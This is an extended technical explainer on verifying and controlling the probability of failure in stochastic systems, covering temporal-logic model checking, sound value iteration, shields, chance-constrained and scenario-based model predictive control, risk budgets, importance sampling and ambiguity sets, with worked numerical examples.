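Extending the horizon step by step may not find that solution either. In one of their examples, the system starts at 0, jumps to any positive whole number the controller chooses, and then counts down by one at each step. The number 1 is unsafe. For any fixed horizon, the controller can jump far enough to stay safe, so the best safety probability is 1. Over an unlimited horizon it is 0, because every countdown reaches 1. The compactness and continuity conditions exclude this case.

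### What current methods can handle

Published measurements of tightness come mostly from very small systems. Both examples in the 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues are one-dimensional, as is the comparison by Laurenti and Lahijanian. Software tools have also been hard to compare. In 2025, a friendly competition for tools that verify stochastic models introduced three new tools and a benchmark based on a water distribution network. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the report on that competition, also introduced simplified benchmarks because some of the tools had not been directly comparable before.

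*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026), for example, still grids the state space of a linear system and makes the controller robust to the resulting error. Barrier certificates avoid the grid when the dynamics are polynomial, because a program can search for B among polynomials that are sums of squares and therefore never negative. But the number of terms in these polynomials also grows quickly with the dimension.

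A controller that is a neural network usually makes the dynamics non-polynomial, so this search no longer applies directly. Laurenti and Lahijanian explain that methods for general dynamics typically divide the safe set into pieces again. One can also train a second neural network as a candidate for B, but a program still has to prove that the three conditions hold at every state. The computation needed for existing proofs grows exponentially with the dimension. Even for the one-dimensional random walk, which has no controller, the neural barrier in the table is weaker than the degree-4 polynomial.

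In *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024) use a method for continuous-time systems that avoids computing a value function. They first find the states the system could reach without noise, then add a buffer wide enough to contain the noisy system with probability 1 − δ, where δ is now the permitted probability of error. The buffer's width grows with the square root of log(1/δ), so reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million widens it by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 100 for earlier bounds that grow with the square root of 1/δ. Jafarpour and colleagues say the method scales to high-dimensional systems.

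However, the guarantee applies to one moment at a time. To cover 1,000 moments with a total failure probability of 0.1%, the engineer needs δ = 0.000001 at each. Such a small δ is practical because the buffer grows slowly as δ shrinks. Even then, the system could leave the safe set between those moments.

### From the model to the machine

All these bounds are theorems about a transition kernel. The bound of 0.975 for the random walk accounts for gridding error, but it is proved for noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If the real machine also drifts by 0.02 per step, a fifth of that standard deviation, its safety probability over 10 steps is roughly 0.95. This is below the certified 0.975, although the theorem is still true of the model. A finer grid would widen the gap by raising the certified figure towards 0.9884.

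The induction that bounds the grid's error also bounds the effect of a wrong model. If the real probability of every set of next states is always within η of the model's, the two safety probabilities differ by at most Nη over N steps. With η = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is 1, so the certificate alone would guarantee nothing about the machine. Measuring η also takes a lot of data. An engineer needs about a million observed transitions to estimate a probability near one half to within 0.001 with 95% confidence, and that covers only one set of next states from one state.

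## Requirements stated in probabilistic temporal logic

The safety probability and the reach-avoid probability each cover one simple pattern of events, but many requirements involve a longer sequence. For example, a delivery vehicle has to collect a parcel before it drives to the customer, and must not crash on the way. Temporal logic is a notation for such requirements, and probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to meet them.

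### Always, eventually and until

An engineer first labels the states of the model, for example as "crash", "depot" or "customer". Three operators then describe when the labels hold during a run:

- G a ("always a") means that a holds at every step.
- F a ("eventually a") means that a holds at some step.
- a U b ("a until b") means that b holds at some step and a holds at every step before it.

The safety probability is the probability of "G safe", and the reach-avoid probability is the probability of "safe U target". The operators are related, because a condition always holds exactly when its negation never holds.

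The probability operator P adds a limit. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the vehicle's requirement is

P≥0.9 [ ¬crash U (depot ∧ (¬crash U customer)) ].

The formula means that, with probability at least 0.9, the vehicle reaches the depot without crashing and then reaches the customer without crashing. Writing "G ¬crash" instead would also forbid a crash at any time after the delivery, and a vehicle that drives forever with some risk on each trip has zero probability of never crashing.

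The logic PCTL allows one probability operator inside another. For example, P≥0.99 [G P≥0.9 [F charger]] requires that, with probability at least 0.99, the vehicle never enters a state from which its chance of reaching a charger is below 0.9. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes the standard procedure for checking such nested formulas. The program first labels the states that satisfy the inner formula, then uses that label like any other when it checks the outer formula.

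### An automaton that remembers the parcel

Suppose the vehicle starts at a junction, with the depot on the left and the customer on the right. Whichever way it tries to turn, a navigation error sends it the other way with probability 0.1. Each trip back to the junction ends in a crash with probability 0.05.

The best turn depends on whether the vehicle has already been to the depot, which the junction state doesn't record. Model checking adds the missing memory with an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of a run and changes state accordingly. For this formula it needs three states:

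- State 0: no parcel yet. It moves to state 1 when the vehicle reaches the depot.
- State 1: parcel on board. It moves to state 2 when the vehicle reaches the customer.
- State 2: delivered. This is the accepting state.

A crash ends the run, so the automaton then stays where it is and never accepts. (A general-purpose program would add a fourth state for failure.)

The next step is to form the product MDP, in which each state pairs a vehicle position with an automaton state. The probability of satisfying the formula is the probability of reaching a pair with automaton state 2, which value iteration or linear programming can compute. Let v1 be the highest such probability from the junction with a parcel. Turning right delivers the parcel with probability 0.9. Otherwise the vehicle is back at the depot and returns to the junction with probability 0.95, so v1 = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 × v1, which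 gives 0.994. For the junction without a parcel, the same reasoning gives v0 = 0.9 × 0.95 × v1 + 0.1 × 0.95 × v0, or 0.940. The table shows the value of each turn if the vehicle acts optimally afterwards.

| At the junction | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Without the parcel | 0.940 | 0.898 |
| With the parcel | 0.950 | 0.994 |

The best policy turns left before collecting the parcel and right afterwards, and it meets the requirement of 0.9. Without the automaton's memory, the vehicle would succeed with probability 0.65 by always turning the same way and 0.86 by tossing a coin each time. If the requirement had to hold for every policy, the program would instead compute the lowest probability of success, which is 0.45.

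Some formulas can't be satisfied in a finite time. For example, "G F charger" requires the vehicle to keep returning to the charger forever. Tkachev and colleagues prove that, for events described by automata, the problem always reduces to either reaching a goal set at least once or visiting it infinitely often. In a finite MDP, the second case also becomes a reachability problem. The program finds end components, which are sets of states that the system can stay in forever while still being able to move between any two of them. It keeps those that contain an accepting state and computes the probability of reaching one. The method's main drawback is the size of the product, which multiplies the number of model states by the number of automaton states. The automaton can grow very quickly with the length of the formula.

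### When the iteration stops too early

Once the problem is reduced to reaching a set of states, most model checkers use value iteration. They start with the value 1 in the target states and 0 elsewhere, and apply the dynamic programming recursion repeatedly. After k iterations, each value is the best probability of reaching the target within k steps. If there is no deadline, the program usually stops when an iteration changes the values by less than some small ε.

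Stopping when an iteration changes the value by less than ε does not bound the error. Suppose that at each step a vehicle crashes with probability 0.00003, parks permanently with probability 0.00001, and otherwise drives on. The probability that it eventually crashes is 0.00003/0.00004 = 0.75. With ε set to one in a million, value iteration stops after about 85,000 iterations and returns 0.725. If both probabilities were 100 times smaller, the true answer would still be 0.75, but the first iteration would change the value by only 0.0000003, so the program would stop there and return a crash probability of almost zero.

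Widely used model checkers have made this mistake. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP where the true probability of reaching the target was 0.75. With ε set to one in a million, both returned 0.7248. Setting ε to one in a hundred million gave 0.7497, but a user could not tell how close that was. The values approach the true probability from below, so when the target is a harmful event, the error makes the system look safer than it is. With the larger ε, the system would have passed a requirement that the probability be at most 0.73.

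It is rarely practical to run the program for a number of iterations that is certain to be enough. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that the known bound on this number is exponential, although far fewer iterations usually suffice.

Haddad and Monmege (2016) solve the problem in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* by computing a second sequence that starts from 1 in every undecided state and approaches the answer from above. The true probability always lies between the two sequences, so when the gap between them is below 2ε, their midpoint is within ε of the true value. For the vehicle that crashes or parks, the gap after k iterations is 0.99996^k, so computing the probability to within one in a million takes about 328,000 iterations. Quatmann and Katoen's example took roughly 300,000.

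The upper sequence can converge to a value above the true probability if the system can stay within a set of states indefinitely, because the equation for the probability then has more than one solution, as it did for the parked robot. If the vehicle can wait in a lay-by indefinitely, for example, the upper bound there never falls below 1. Haddad and Monmege therefore simplify the MDP first. To compute the highest probability, they merge each such set of states, called an end component, into a single state and keep only the actions that lead out of it. To compute the lowest, they merge it with the states that never reach the target, because a policy can stay there forever.

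After this step, the gap provably closes at a minimum rate. If η is the smallest positive transition probability and every undecided state has a path of at most I steps to a decided one under any policy, every I iterations multiply the gap by at most 1 − η^I. With η = 0.1 and I = 5, this guarantees a precision of one in a million after about 6.6 million iterations, though most models need far fewer.

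Quatmann and Katoen's method, sound value iteration, computes the probability of having reached the target within k steps and the probability of still being undecided. It uses these to derive lower and upper bounds on the probability that an undecided run will eventually reach the target. In the crash-or-park example, the first iteration gives the exact answer, since crashes account for 0.00003 of the 0.00004 probability decided so far. On practical benchmarks, the average speed-up was about 20%. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) starts with ordinary value iteration, then checks whether the result can be proved accurate. This adds little work in most cases, but may take many attempts in difficult ones.

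### Checking the checker

A sound algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) lists several examples. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that affects only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. In the model checker mcsta, interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs. Rounding errors can also change a "no" to a "yes" when the true probability is close to the limit.

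Kohlen and colleagues proved interval iteration for reachability probabilities correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if a small trusted core can verify each step. The proof covers everything from the mathematics of MDPs to the low-level code. The program rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value stays between them. The team built the verified code into mcsta and found its speed competitive with existing tools. Earlier verified programs for MDPs used exact arithmetic, which made them too slow to compete.

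### Shields that block risky actions

The values in the product can also protect a system while it learns. A program called a shield checks each action the learner proposes and blocks it if the risk is too high. Because the risk is computed from a model, the shield works from the first episode, before the learner has seen a crash.

Suppose the vehicle's shield blocks any turn with a success probability below 0.9 in the table above. It then blocks a right turn without the parcel (0.898) and allows everything else. This doesn't guarantee that the vehicle meets the requirement, because each figure in the table assumes that the vehicle acts optimally afterwards. A learner that prefers the left-hand road, perhaps because it saves fuel, can keep turning left with the parcel on board. The shield allows all these turns, since each has a value of 0.950, but the vehicle delivers the parcel with a probability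 of only 0.65.

The shield has to either account for the risk that earlier actions have used up or allow only the best action in each state. The RAlph planner does the former by updating its limit after each step. The latter leaves the learner little to learn.

### Temporal logic for continuous signals

Continuous systems can use the same approach after their state space is divided into a grid, but the number of cells soon becomes too large. Signal temporal logic avoids the grid because its basic statements are inequalities about continuous quantities, such as "the temperature is above 20 degrees". Its operators have time limits, so F[0,10] means "at some time in the next ten time units". A controller plans a sequence of inputs that satisfies the formula, applies the first input, measures the new state and plans again.

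In *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, Sadigh and Kapoor (2015) add probabilities to temporal logic through chance constraints, which require each inequality to hold with at least a given probability at each time. In one example, a self-driving car is trying to turn right at a red light while another car approaches. The controller's estimate of the other car's speed has a normally distributed error. At every time step, there must be a direction in which the cars are at least 0.4 units apart with probability at least 0.8.

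For a normal distribution, the probabilistic requirement becomes an ordinary inequality about the expected gap. If the other car is driving straight along one axis, its position t seconds ahead has a standard deviation of σt, and the expected gap along that axis must be at least 0.4 + 0.84σt. With σ = 0, a gap of 0.4 is always enough, and the simulated car turned before the other one had passed. With σ = 0.4, the required gap two seconds ahead is 1.07, and the simulated car waited. Each round of planning took less than two seconds on a laptop processor.

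The 0.8 applies to each step separately, so the probability of coming too close at some point in the 20-step plan can be much higher than 20%.

*Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues, 2017) instead limits the probability of violating the whole formula. In its case study, a room's temperature must stay above a reference value whenever someone is in it, over 12 hours in half-hour steps. The permitted probability of failure is 10%, which the method divides equally among the 24 rounds of planning (about 0.42% each) and then among the parts of the formula. This produces linear inequalities that a standard solver can handle.

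In 200 simulated runs, the room was never too cold while occupied. This shows with 95% confidence that the probability of failure was below about 1.5%, so the controller was much more cautious than the 10% limit required. The fans used 2.51 kWh on average, compared with 12.22 kWh for a worst-case controller and 1,337 kWh for a plan fixed in advance, which couldn't respond to measurements. The comparison with the worst-case controller is hard to interpret because that method needs bounded noise, so Farahani and colleagues cut the noise off at one standard deviation on either side of the mean. The worst-case controller used more energy but still didn't protect against the full range of disturbances.

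Dividing the probability among the steps can also rule out good plans. To ensure that an event happens within three steps with probability 0.9, the method requires each step to have a probability of at least 0.3 of being the one where the event first happens. A plan that is certain to succeed at the first step would fail this test, because that probability would be zero for the other two steps.

### Correct proofs of incomplete requirements

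All these methods take the formula as given. Wang and Chapman likewise limit their survey to systems with already specified performance criteria. A correct proof can still create false confidence if the formula leaves something out.

The delivery requirement, for example, has no deadline, so its 94% includes runs in which the vehicle takes many wrong turns. It also does not cover a crash on the way home. The formula for the heated room sets no upper limit on the temperature, and the controller's objective rewards extra warmth, although it also penalises airflow. If a faulty sensor reported that the room was empty all day, the formula would be true at any temperature.

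The meaning of "until" can vary. Normally, "a until b" requires b to happen. In Sadigh and Kapoor's program, "until" without a time limit also holds if a stays true to the end of the planning horizon and b never happens. A vehicle that stays parked would then satisfy "no crash until delivery".

A system may also satisfy a formula and still be unsafe because its beliefs are wrong. In another of Sadigh and Kapoor's simulations, a small drone had to fly below a ceiling whose position it learned from its sensors. The formula required it to stay in the region it believed to be safe with probability 0.95. Its initial belief was wrong, so its first plan satisfied the formula but went through the real ceiling.

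A written formula is arguably easier to inspect and correct than a penalty hidden in a reward function. An engineer who notices the missing deadline can add one and compute the probability again. Requiring delivery within three moves lowers the vehicle's best probability of meeting the requirement from 0.94 to 0.77, while allowing five moves gives 0.92. Of these two deadlines, only the longer one lets the vehicle meet the requirement with a probability of at least 0.9.

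The engineer can also use the model checker to look for omissions. She can compute the probability that the room is ever occupied, to check that the formula isn't trivially true. Or she can search for the slowest policy that still meets the delivery requirement and see whether she would accept it. Updating the model during operation helps with mistaken beliefs. The drone reached its goal safely because it kept correcting its estimate of the ceiling and replanning.

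These replies work only for omissions that somebody thinks to look for and that the model can represent. If the vehicle's model contains no ambulances, no formula about the model's states can require the vehicle to let one pass, and no query to the model checker will reveal the omission.

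## Limits on the probability of failure over a planning horizon

A model checker can find the policy most likely to meet a requirement, but the safest policy may be slow or expensive. An operator usually wants the cheapest policy whose probability of failure stays below a limit. If Z is the cumulative cost and ε the permitted probability, the problem is

minimise E[Z] subject to P(the state is unsafe at some step from 1 to N) ≤ ε.

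Geibel and Wysotzki's learner approached this problem by trial and error. A planner with a model can calculate the risk in advance.

### Each step or the whole run

A stepwise chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at each step separately, while a joint chance constraint limits the probability of any violation over the whole run. If violations at different steps are independent, a limit of 5% at each of 20 steps allows about a 64% probability of at least one violation (1 − 0.95^20). Without independence, that probability can be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how the violations cluster.

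Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, argue that a joint constraint is more meaningful than stepwise constraints for a vehicle that must avoid obstacles, because it directly limits the risk of the whole mission. Stepwise constraints are easier to compute because they need only the distribution of the state at one time, not of whole runs. They also suit harms that matter only if they happen often. Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, give the examples of a building that is occasionally too cold and a wind turbine whose blades wear out sooner if they are often under high stress.

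### Splitting the limit among the steps

The usual way to meet a joint limit is to replace it with stepwise ones. Let p(t) be the probability that step t is unsafe. Adding these probabilities counts a run with three unsafe steps three times, so

P(some step is unsafe) ≤ p(1) + p(2) + … + p(N).

By the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of the probabilities that each step is unsafe. This sum is the expected number of unsafe steps. To meet a joint limit of 5% over 20 steps, the planner can therefore limit the probability at each step to 5%/20 = 0.25%.

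If violations are independent, the true probability of failure can still reach 4.9% under the stepwise limits, close to the 5% the operator was willing to accept. But real violations tend to cluster. If every overflow lasts ten steps, the same limits keep the true probability at or below 0.5%, a tenth of the accepted risk. If all 20 steps fail together, they keep it at or below 0.25%.

A planner that penalises the union bound can prefer the riskier of two policies. In an example from *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, by Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, one policy fails at the first of three steps with probability 0.1 and then stays unsafe. Another fails only at the last step, with probability 0.2. The union bound adds up the probability of being unsafe at each step, which gives 0.3 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second. If the two policies have equal cost,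 the planner prefers the second, although it is twice as likely to fail.

Long missions make the stepwise limits very strict. Over 1,000 steps, a joint limit of 5% leaves 0.005% for each step, and Wang and Gros warn that such limits soon amount to forbidding violations altogether. The extra clearance that a stricter limit requires depends on the noise. Suppose a robot's position error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The robot must plan to pass 16 centimetres from a wall to keep the probability of touching it at 5%. The distance rises to 28 centimetres for a limit of 0.25% and to 39 centimetres for 0.005%. It would grow much faster as the limit tightened if the noise produced large errors more often.

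The planner can recover some of the loss by dividing the limit unevenly. Suppose the robot crosses an open hall in 20 steps and passes close to a pillar at only one of them. Equal shares require a distance of 28 centimetres at the pillar. If the planner assigns 0.01% to each of the other 19 steps, 4.81% remains for the pillar, and 17 centimetres is enough. The other steps now need 37 centimetres, which is easy to keep in an open hall. In 2008, Ono and Williams proposed a method that optimises the shares together with the route. Wang and Gros point out that the method takes a lot of computation and is still conservative, since it also adds up the risks of failures that coincide.

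### A state that remembers failure

Planners use the union bound partly because it is a sum over time steps, which dynamic programming can handle by adding a penalty of λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for every unsafe step. A limit on the joint probability of failure doesn't split into penalties for single steps. It becomes a reward of λ for each run that stays safe to the end, and whether a run gets the reward depends on every state it has visited.

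This history matters now because the robot still has costs to minimize after a failure. When the only aim was to stay safe, all actions were equally good after a failure. Suppose a robot has one step left. Driving carefully costs 3 and is certain to be safe, while driving fast costs 1 and causes a collision with probability 0.1. With λ = 50, a robot that has been safe so far should drive carefully, because 3 − 50 = −47 is lower than 1 − 0.9 × 50 = −44. A robot in the same position that has already had a collision should drive fast, because it has lost the bonus and driving fast costs less.

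Schmid and colleagues therefore add a binary state b, which starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 at the first unsafe state. The recursion becomes

J(N, x, b) = g(x) − λb, and

J(t, x, b) = the minimum over u of c(x, u) + E[J(t+1, x′, b′)].

The binary state b works like the automaton that kept a record of the parcel. It adds little computation, because after b becomes 0 the best policy is the one with the lowest cost, which the program computes only once for all values of λ.

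A higher λ never makes the resulting policy less safe, so the program can search for the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. The search ends with one policy just below the required safety and one at or above it. Choosing between them at random before the run gives exactly the required probability. Schmid and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra cost of this mixture over the optimum, and that bound at least halves with each step of the search.

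A simulation tested the method on a vehicle that had to avoid forbidden areas for 20 steps with probability 0.9. The cost of each step was the squared distance from the centre of the map. The method's policy, which used a single penalty for failure, had an average total cost of 7,260, compared with 7,580 for an equally safe policy that used a penalty for every unsafe step. After a failure, the repeated penalty makes the vehicle leave the forbidden area as fast as possible, while the single penalty lets it drive on through.

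On a second map, where the lowest-cost places were forbidden, the reduction in average cost was larger. With a required safety of 0.6, the average cost was 4,122, compared with 5,822 under the union bound. With a required safety of only 0.1, the average costs were 1,522 and 4,113. However, few operators would accept a 90% chance of failure, and Schmid and colleagues note that the union bound's error vanishes as the safety approaches 1. The case for the binary state is therefore strongest when the limit is loose or some risk is unavoidable.

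Their fishery example is of the second kind. The aim is to catch as much fish as possible in 100 steps while keeping the stock above 13 units throughout with probability 0.75. Below that level the stock almost never recovers. According to the union bound, no policy could meet this requirement, but the binary-state method found one with an average catch of 130.13 units. A policy with repeated charges, tuned to have the same true probability of safety, caught 121.69 units.

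### How a planner uses the permitted failures

The fishery policies also show that a permitted failure probability of 25% can let boats exhaust the stock. Under the binary-state policy, the boats catch whatever is left once the stock is in serious danger. Under the policy with repeated charges, they spare the stock until near the end, then deliberately fish it to collapse when few charges remain. Schmid and colleagues call such behaviour "controversial" and say that their formulation suits systems that start afresh after each run and have nothing left to protect after a violation.

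*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* proposes a remedy that minimises only the cost of safe runs, which changes the kind of failure as well as the cost. In its tests, a robot had to reach a target within 15 steps with probability 0.6. Under the standard formulation, the robot often stayed near its starting point to save energy and took a cautious route in the remaining runs. Loosening the limit didn't lower the cost of successful runs, but only increased the number of runs the robot abandoned.

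Under the new formulation, the robot takes shortcuts close to obstacles. The average cost of a successful run fell from 9.21 to 7.04 on a map with many obstacles, but barely changed on the simplest map. The tests count never setting out and hitting an obstacle as the same kind of failure. At the same 60% success rate, the new policy replaces many missed deliveries with failures near obstacles. This is an improvement for an operator who cares about the cost of completed deliveries, but possibly not for people near the obstacles. An operator who also cares about their safety needs separate limits for collisions and missed deliveries.

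### Replanning with sampled disturbances

Dynamic programming on a grid is impractical for systems with many variables. Model predictive control (MPC) avoids computing an action for every state. Like Sadigh and Kapoor's controller, it plans a sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies only the first and then plans again. Stochastic MPC adds chance constraints to each plan.

Even a single chance constraint is usually hard to compute exactly. The scenario approach replaces it with K randomly sampled sequences of disturbances, called scenarios. The controller then looks for the plan that minimizes its objective function while satisfying the constraint in every scenario.

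For example, a tank should be as full as possible without overflowing, so the plan leaves just enough room for the largest of K sampled inflows. The real inflow comes from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 values. The tank overflows only if the real inflow is the largest, which has probability 1/(K + 1). With nine sampled inflows, this is 10%.

For linear systems with convex constraints, Schildbach and colleagues prove the general bound

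expected probability of a violation at the next step ≤ ρ/(K + 1).

The support rank ρ is the number of independent directions in which the constraint can restrict the plan. For the next step, ρ is at most the number of control inputs. The expectation is over the random draw of scenarios, so an unlucky draw can produce a riskier plan.

Wang and Gros use an older and stricter bound. To limit the probability of failure over a whole plan to ε, with a probability of at most β that the scenarios mislead the planner, it is enough to draw

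K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

scenarios, where d is the number of inputs to be chosen. The last column of the table applies this to a plan with 20 inputs and β equal to one in a million.

| Permitted probability | Scenarios for the next step, ρ = 1 | Scenarios for the next step, ρ = 2 | Scenarios for a whole plan of 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 | 677 |
| 5% | 19 | 39 | 1,353 |
| 1% | 99 | 199 | 6,764 |
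| 0.25% | 399 | 799 | 27,053 |

Schildbach and colleagues tested the 19 scenarios in the first row on a system with two variables, both of which had to stay at or above 1. Of 10,000 simulated steps, 9.87% violated the constraint, almost exactly the permitted share. Earlier scenario methods needed about 400 scenarios for the same task and violated the constraint in about 0.05% of steps, far below the permitted share. With only 19 scenarios, one extreme sample can distort a plan. Drawing 1,295 scenarios and discarding 100 restrictive ones reduced the standard deviation of the cost per step from 0.54 to 0.42.

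The 10% limits the average share of steps with a violation, so far more than 10% of runs can contain one. If violations were independent across steps, 88% of 20-step runs would have at least one. The bound also assumes that a plan satisfying all the scenarios exists at every step, which the method doesn't guarantee. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves, for a related controller and under stated assumptions, that if the first plan is feasible, all later ones are too. Engineers still use sampling when they have data instead of a model, as in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026).

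### A limit that renews itself

A joint limit on each plan doesn't impose a joint limit on the whole mission. Suppose every plan covers 20 steps and is allowed a 5% probability of failure. The controller applies the first input, discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one with a new 5% allowance. Each plan can place its whole allowance on the first step. If they all do, the mission has a 5% risk at every step, and the probability of failure within 20 steps is again 64%.

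If each plan spreads its risk evenly, the risk per step is 0.25%, and a mission of 200 steps fails with probability 39%. If each plan places all its risk on its last step, which a later plan always replaces, the mission may have almost no risk. The operator therefore can't tell how safe the mission is from the limit on the plans alone. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) likewise say in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* that the true probability of a violation under MPC is difficult to assess.

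The natural solution is a risk budget, which sets a total permitted probability of failure for the whole mission. Each plan uses part of that total. The RAlph planner updates its limit after each step, and the room controller of Farahani and colleagues divides its permitted probability among the rounds of planning.

The risk budget for the rest of a mission has to take account of good or bad luck so far. Suppose a plan has a 95% probability of completing a mission safely, and nothing can go wrong in the first hour. After that hour, half of all runs are in a good position, where the original plan has a 99% probability of success, and half are in a bad one, where it has 91%, so the average is still 95%. If the controller now applies the 95% requirement again, it may take extra risks in the good position and lower the probability of success there to 95%. In the bad position, there may be no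 plan that reaches 95%. If the best available plan there has a 91% probability of success, the overall probability falls to 93%.

Wang and Gros avoid this by comparing each new plan with the old one. From the current state, the new plan must be at least γ times as likely to succeed as the rest of the old plan, where γ is at most 1. The rest of the old plan always meets this condition, so the controller always has a permitted plan. With γ = 1, the example keeps its 99% and 91%, and therefore its overall 95%. A slightly lower γ lets the controller give up some safety to reduce cost. If the first plan succeeds with probability S and the controller replans n times, the mission succeeds with probability at least S × γ^n.

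In Wang and Gros's test, the first plan had to succeed with probability 0.98 and the controller replanned ten times with γ = 0.99, which guaranteed a mission success probability of at least 0.98 × 0.99^10 = 0.8863. Only 0.12% of 100,000 simulated missions failed, about a hundredth of the 11.4% that the guarantee allowed. Wang and Gros attribute the gap to the conservative scenario bound. A more exact calculation might have allowed lower-cost plans.

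The method also requires every plan to extend to the end of the mission, so long missions need a lot of computation. The controller estimates the old plan's remaining probability of success from simulated runs, and these estimates are unreliable when failures are rare. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) instead limits a discounted sum of violation probabilities and adjusts the limit over time so that a feasible plan always exists. This works even with unbounded disturbances, but discounting gives later violations less weight.

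A risk budget for one mission doesn't limit the total risk over several missions. A vehicle that uses up a new 5% budget every day has a 23% chance of failing at least once in five days.

### A limit with no final step

Cordiano and colleagues avoid renewing the limit by computing one policy for the entire future. They add a quantity to the state that equals 1 at the first unsafe step and 0 at every other step. This is another form of Geibel and Wysotzki's one-time cost, and it turns the problem into a constrained MDP. Because the costs are discounted and the failures aren't, the best policy changes over time. The state therefore also includes the current discount factor, so that the policy can depend on how much time has passed.

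An unlimited horizon makes some limits impossible to meet. The two heated rooms, for example, are certain to leave their temperature range eventually, because the noise never fades. Cordiano and colleagues show that a limit can still be achievable with unbounded noise if the noise shrinks as the system settles. Suppose the expected squared distance from the resting point halves at every step, and the system is unsafe at a distance of 1 or more. By Markov's inequality, a system that starts at distance 0.1 is unsafe at step t with probability at most 0.01 × 0.5^t. Adding these bounds over all steps gives a probability of at most 2% that the system ever fails. From a starting distance of 0.2, the bound is 8%.

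They also prove that their algorithm converges to an optimal policy that meets the limit and doesn't randomise. The delivery robot at the fork had to randomise, so this result must depend on conditions that exclude such cases. For continuous systems, a neural network approximates the values before operation begins. This leaves much less to compute at each step than MPC does. The approximation introduces errors, so an operator would still have to test the trained controller's failure probability.

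## When the probabilities are uncertain

The methods described so far take their probabilities from a model or estimate them from samples, so an error in those probabilities carries over into the calculated risk. An operator can check a finished controller by running it, but confirming that failures are rare takes very many runs.

### Counting clean runs

Suppose a controller completes n independent runs without a failure. If its failure probability per run is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/n. Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run takes an hour, that is almost three and a half years of continuous operation.

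A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need about 47,000 runs in total. A controller also has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that fails in 1 run in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, a controller can fail in at most about 3.5 runs per million.

### Making failures common in a simulator

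Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulated runs needed. The simulator draws disturbances from a distribution that makes failures common, then multiplies each failure by a weight. The weight is the probability density of the run's disturbances under the original distribution divided by their density under the new one. The weighted average has the correct expectation as long as the new distribution can produce every failure that the original can.

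Suppose a drone crashes if a gust exceeds 4 standard deviations, and gusts are normally distributed with mean 0. The crash probability is 0.000032. Ordinary simulation needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. If the simulator shifts the mean of the gusts to 4 standard deviations, half the runs end in a crash, and about 450 runs give the same accuracy.

Suppose the drone also crashes if a gust from the opposite direction exceeds 3 standard deviations. The true crash probability is then about 0.0014. The shifted simulator produces such a gust about once in 800 billion runs, so its estimate will almost certainly still be about 0.000032, which is 44 times too low. The estimated standard error will be as small as before. An engineer therefore has to know how the system can fail before she chooses the new distribution.

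Long runs cause another problem because the weights of their steps multiply. If the simulator shifts the noise by half a standard deviation in each of 100 steps, the average weight is 1 but the average squared weight is e^25, or about 70 billion. Almost all runs then have a negligible weight, and a few dominate the estimate.

Importance sampling also can't correct a wrong model. If the real gusts have a standard deviation 10% larger than the simulated ones, the probability of a gust above the original limit is about 0.00014, more than four times the simulated figure.

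### Sets of possible distributions

An engineer who doesn't trust a single distribution can use an ambiguity set, a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one. She then computes the worst expectation over the set, which is the highest expected cost or the lowest safety probability under any of its members. Three kinds of set are common:

- An interval set gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability.
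- A moment set contains all distributions whose mean and variance lie within given limits.
- A Wasserstein ball contains all distributions within a given distance, the radius, of a central one, which is often the distribution of the samples. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.

Moment sets can give very cautious risk estimates. Among all distributions of gusts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest probability of a gust of 4 or more is 1/17, or 5.9%, compared with 0.003% for the normal distribution. More data makes the estimates of the mean and variance more precise, but it doesn't lower the 5.9%. A Wasserstein ball can shrink towards the true distribution as the sample grows. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) prefer it for this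 reason when planning a robot's route.

The worst-case collision probability is computed by moving the sampled positions into the obstacle, nearest first, until the average distance moved across all samples reaches the radius. Suppose there are 100 sampled positions, each with probability 1%, and the nearest four are 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres from an obstacle. Moving these four into the obstacle brings the average distance moved to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1 centimetre. With a radius of 1 centimetre, the worst-case collision probability is 4%, although none of the original samples hit the obstacle.

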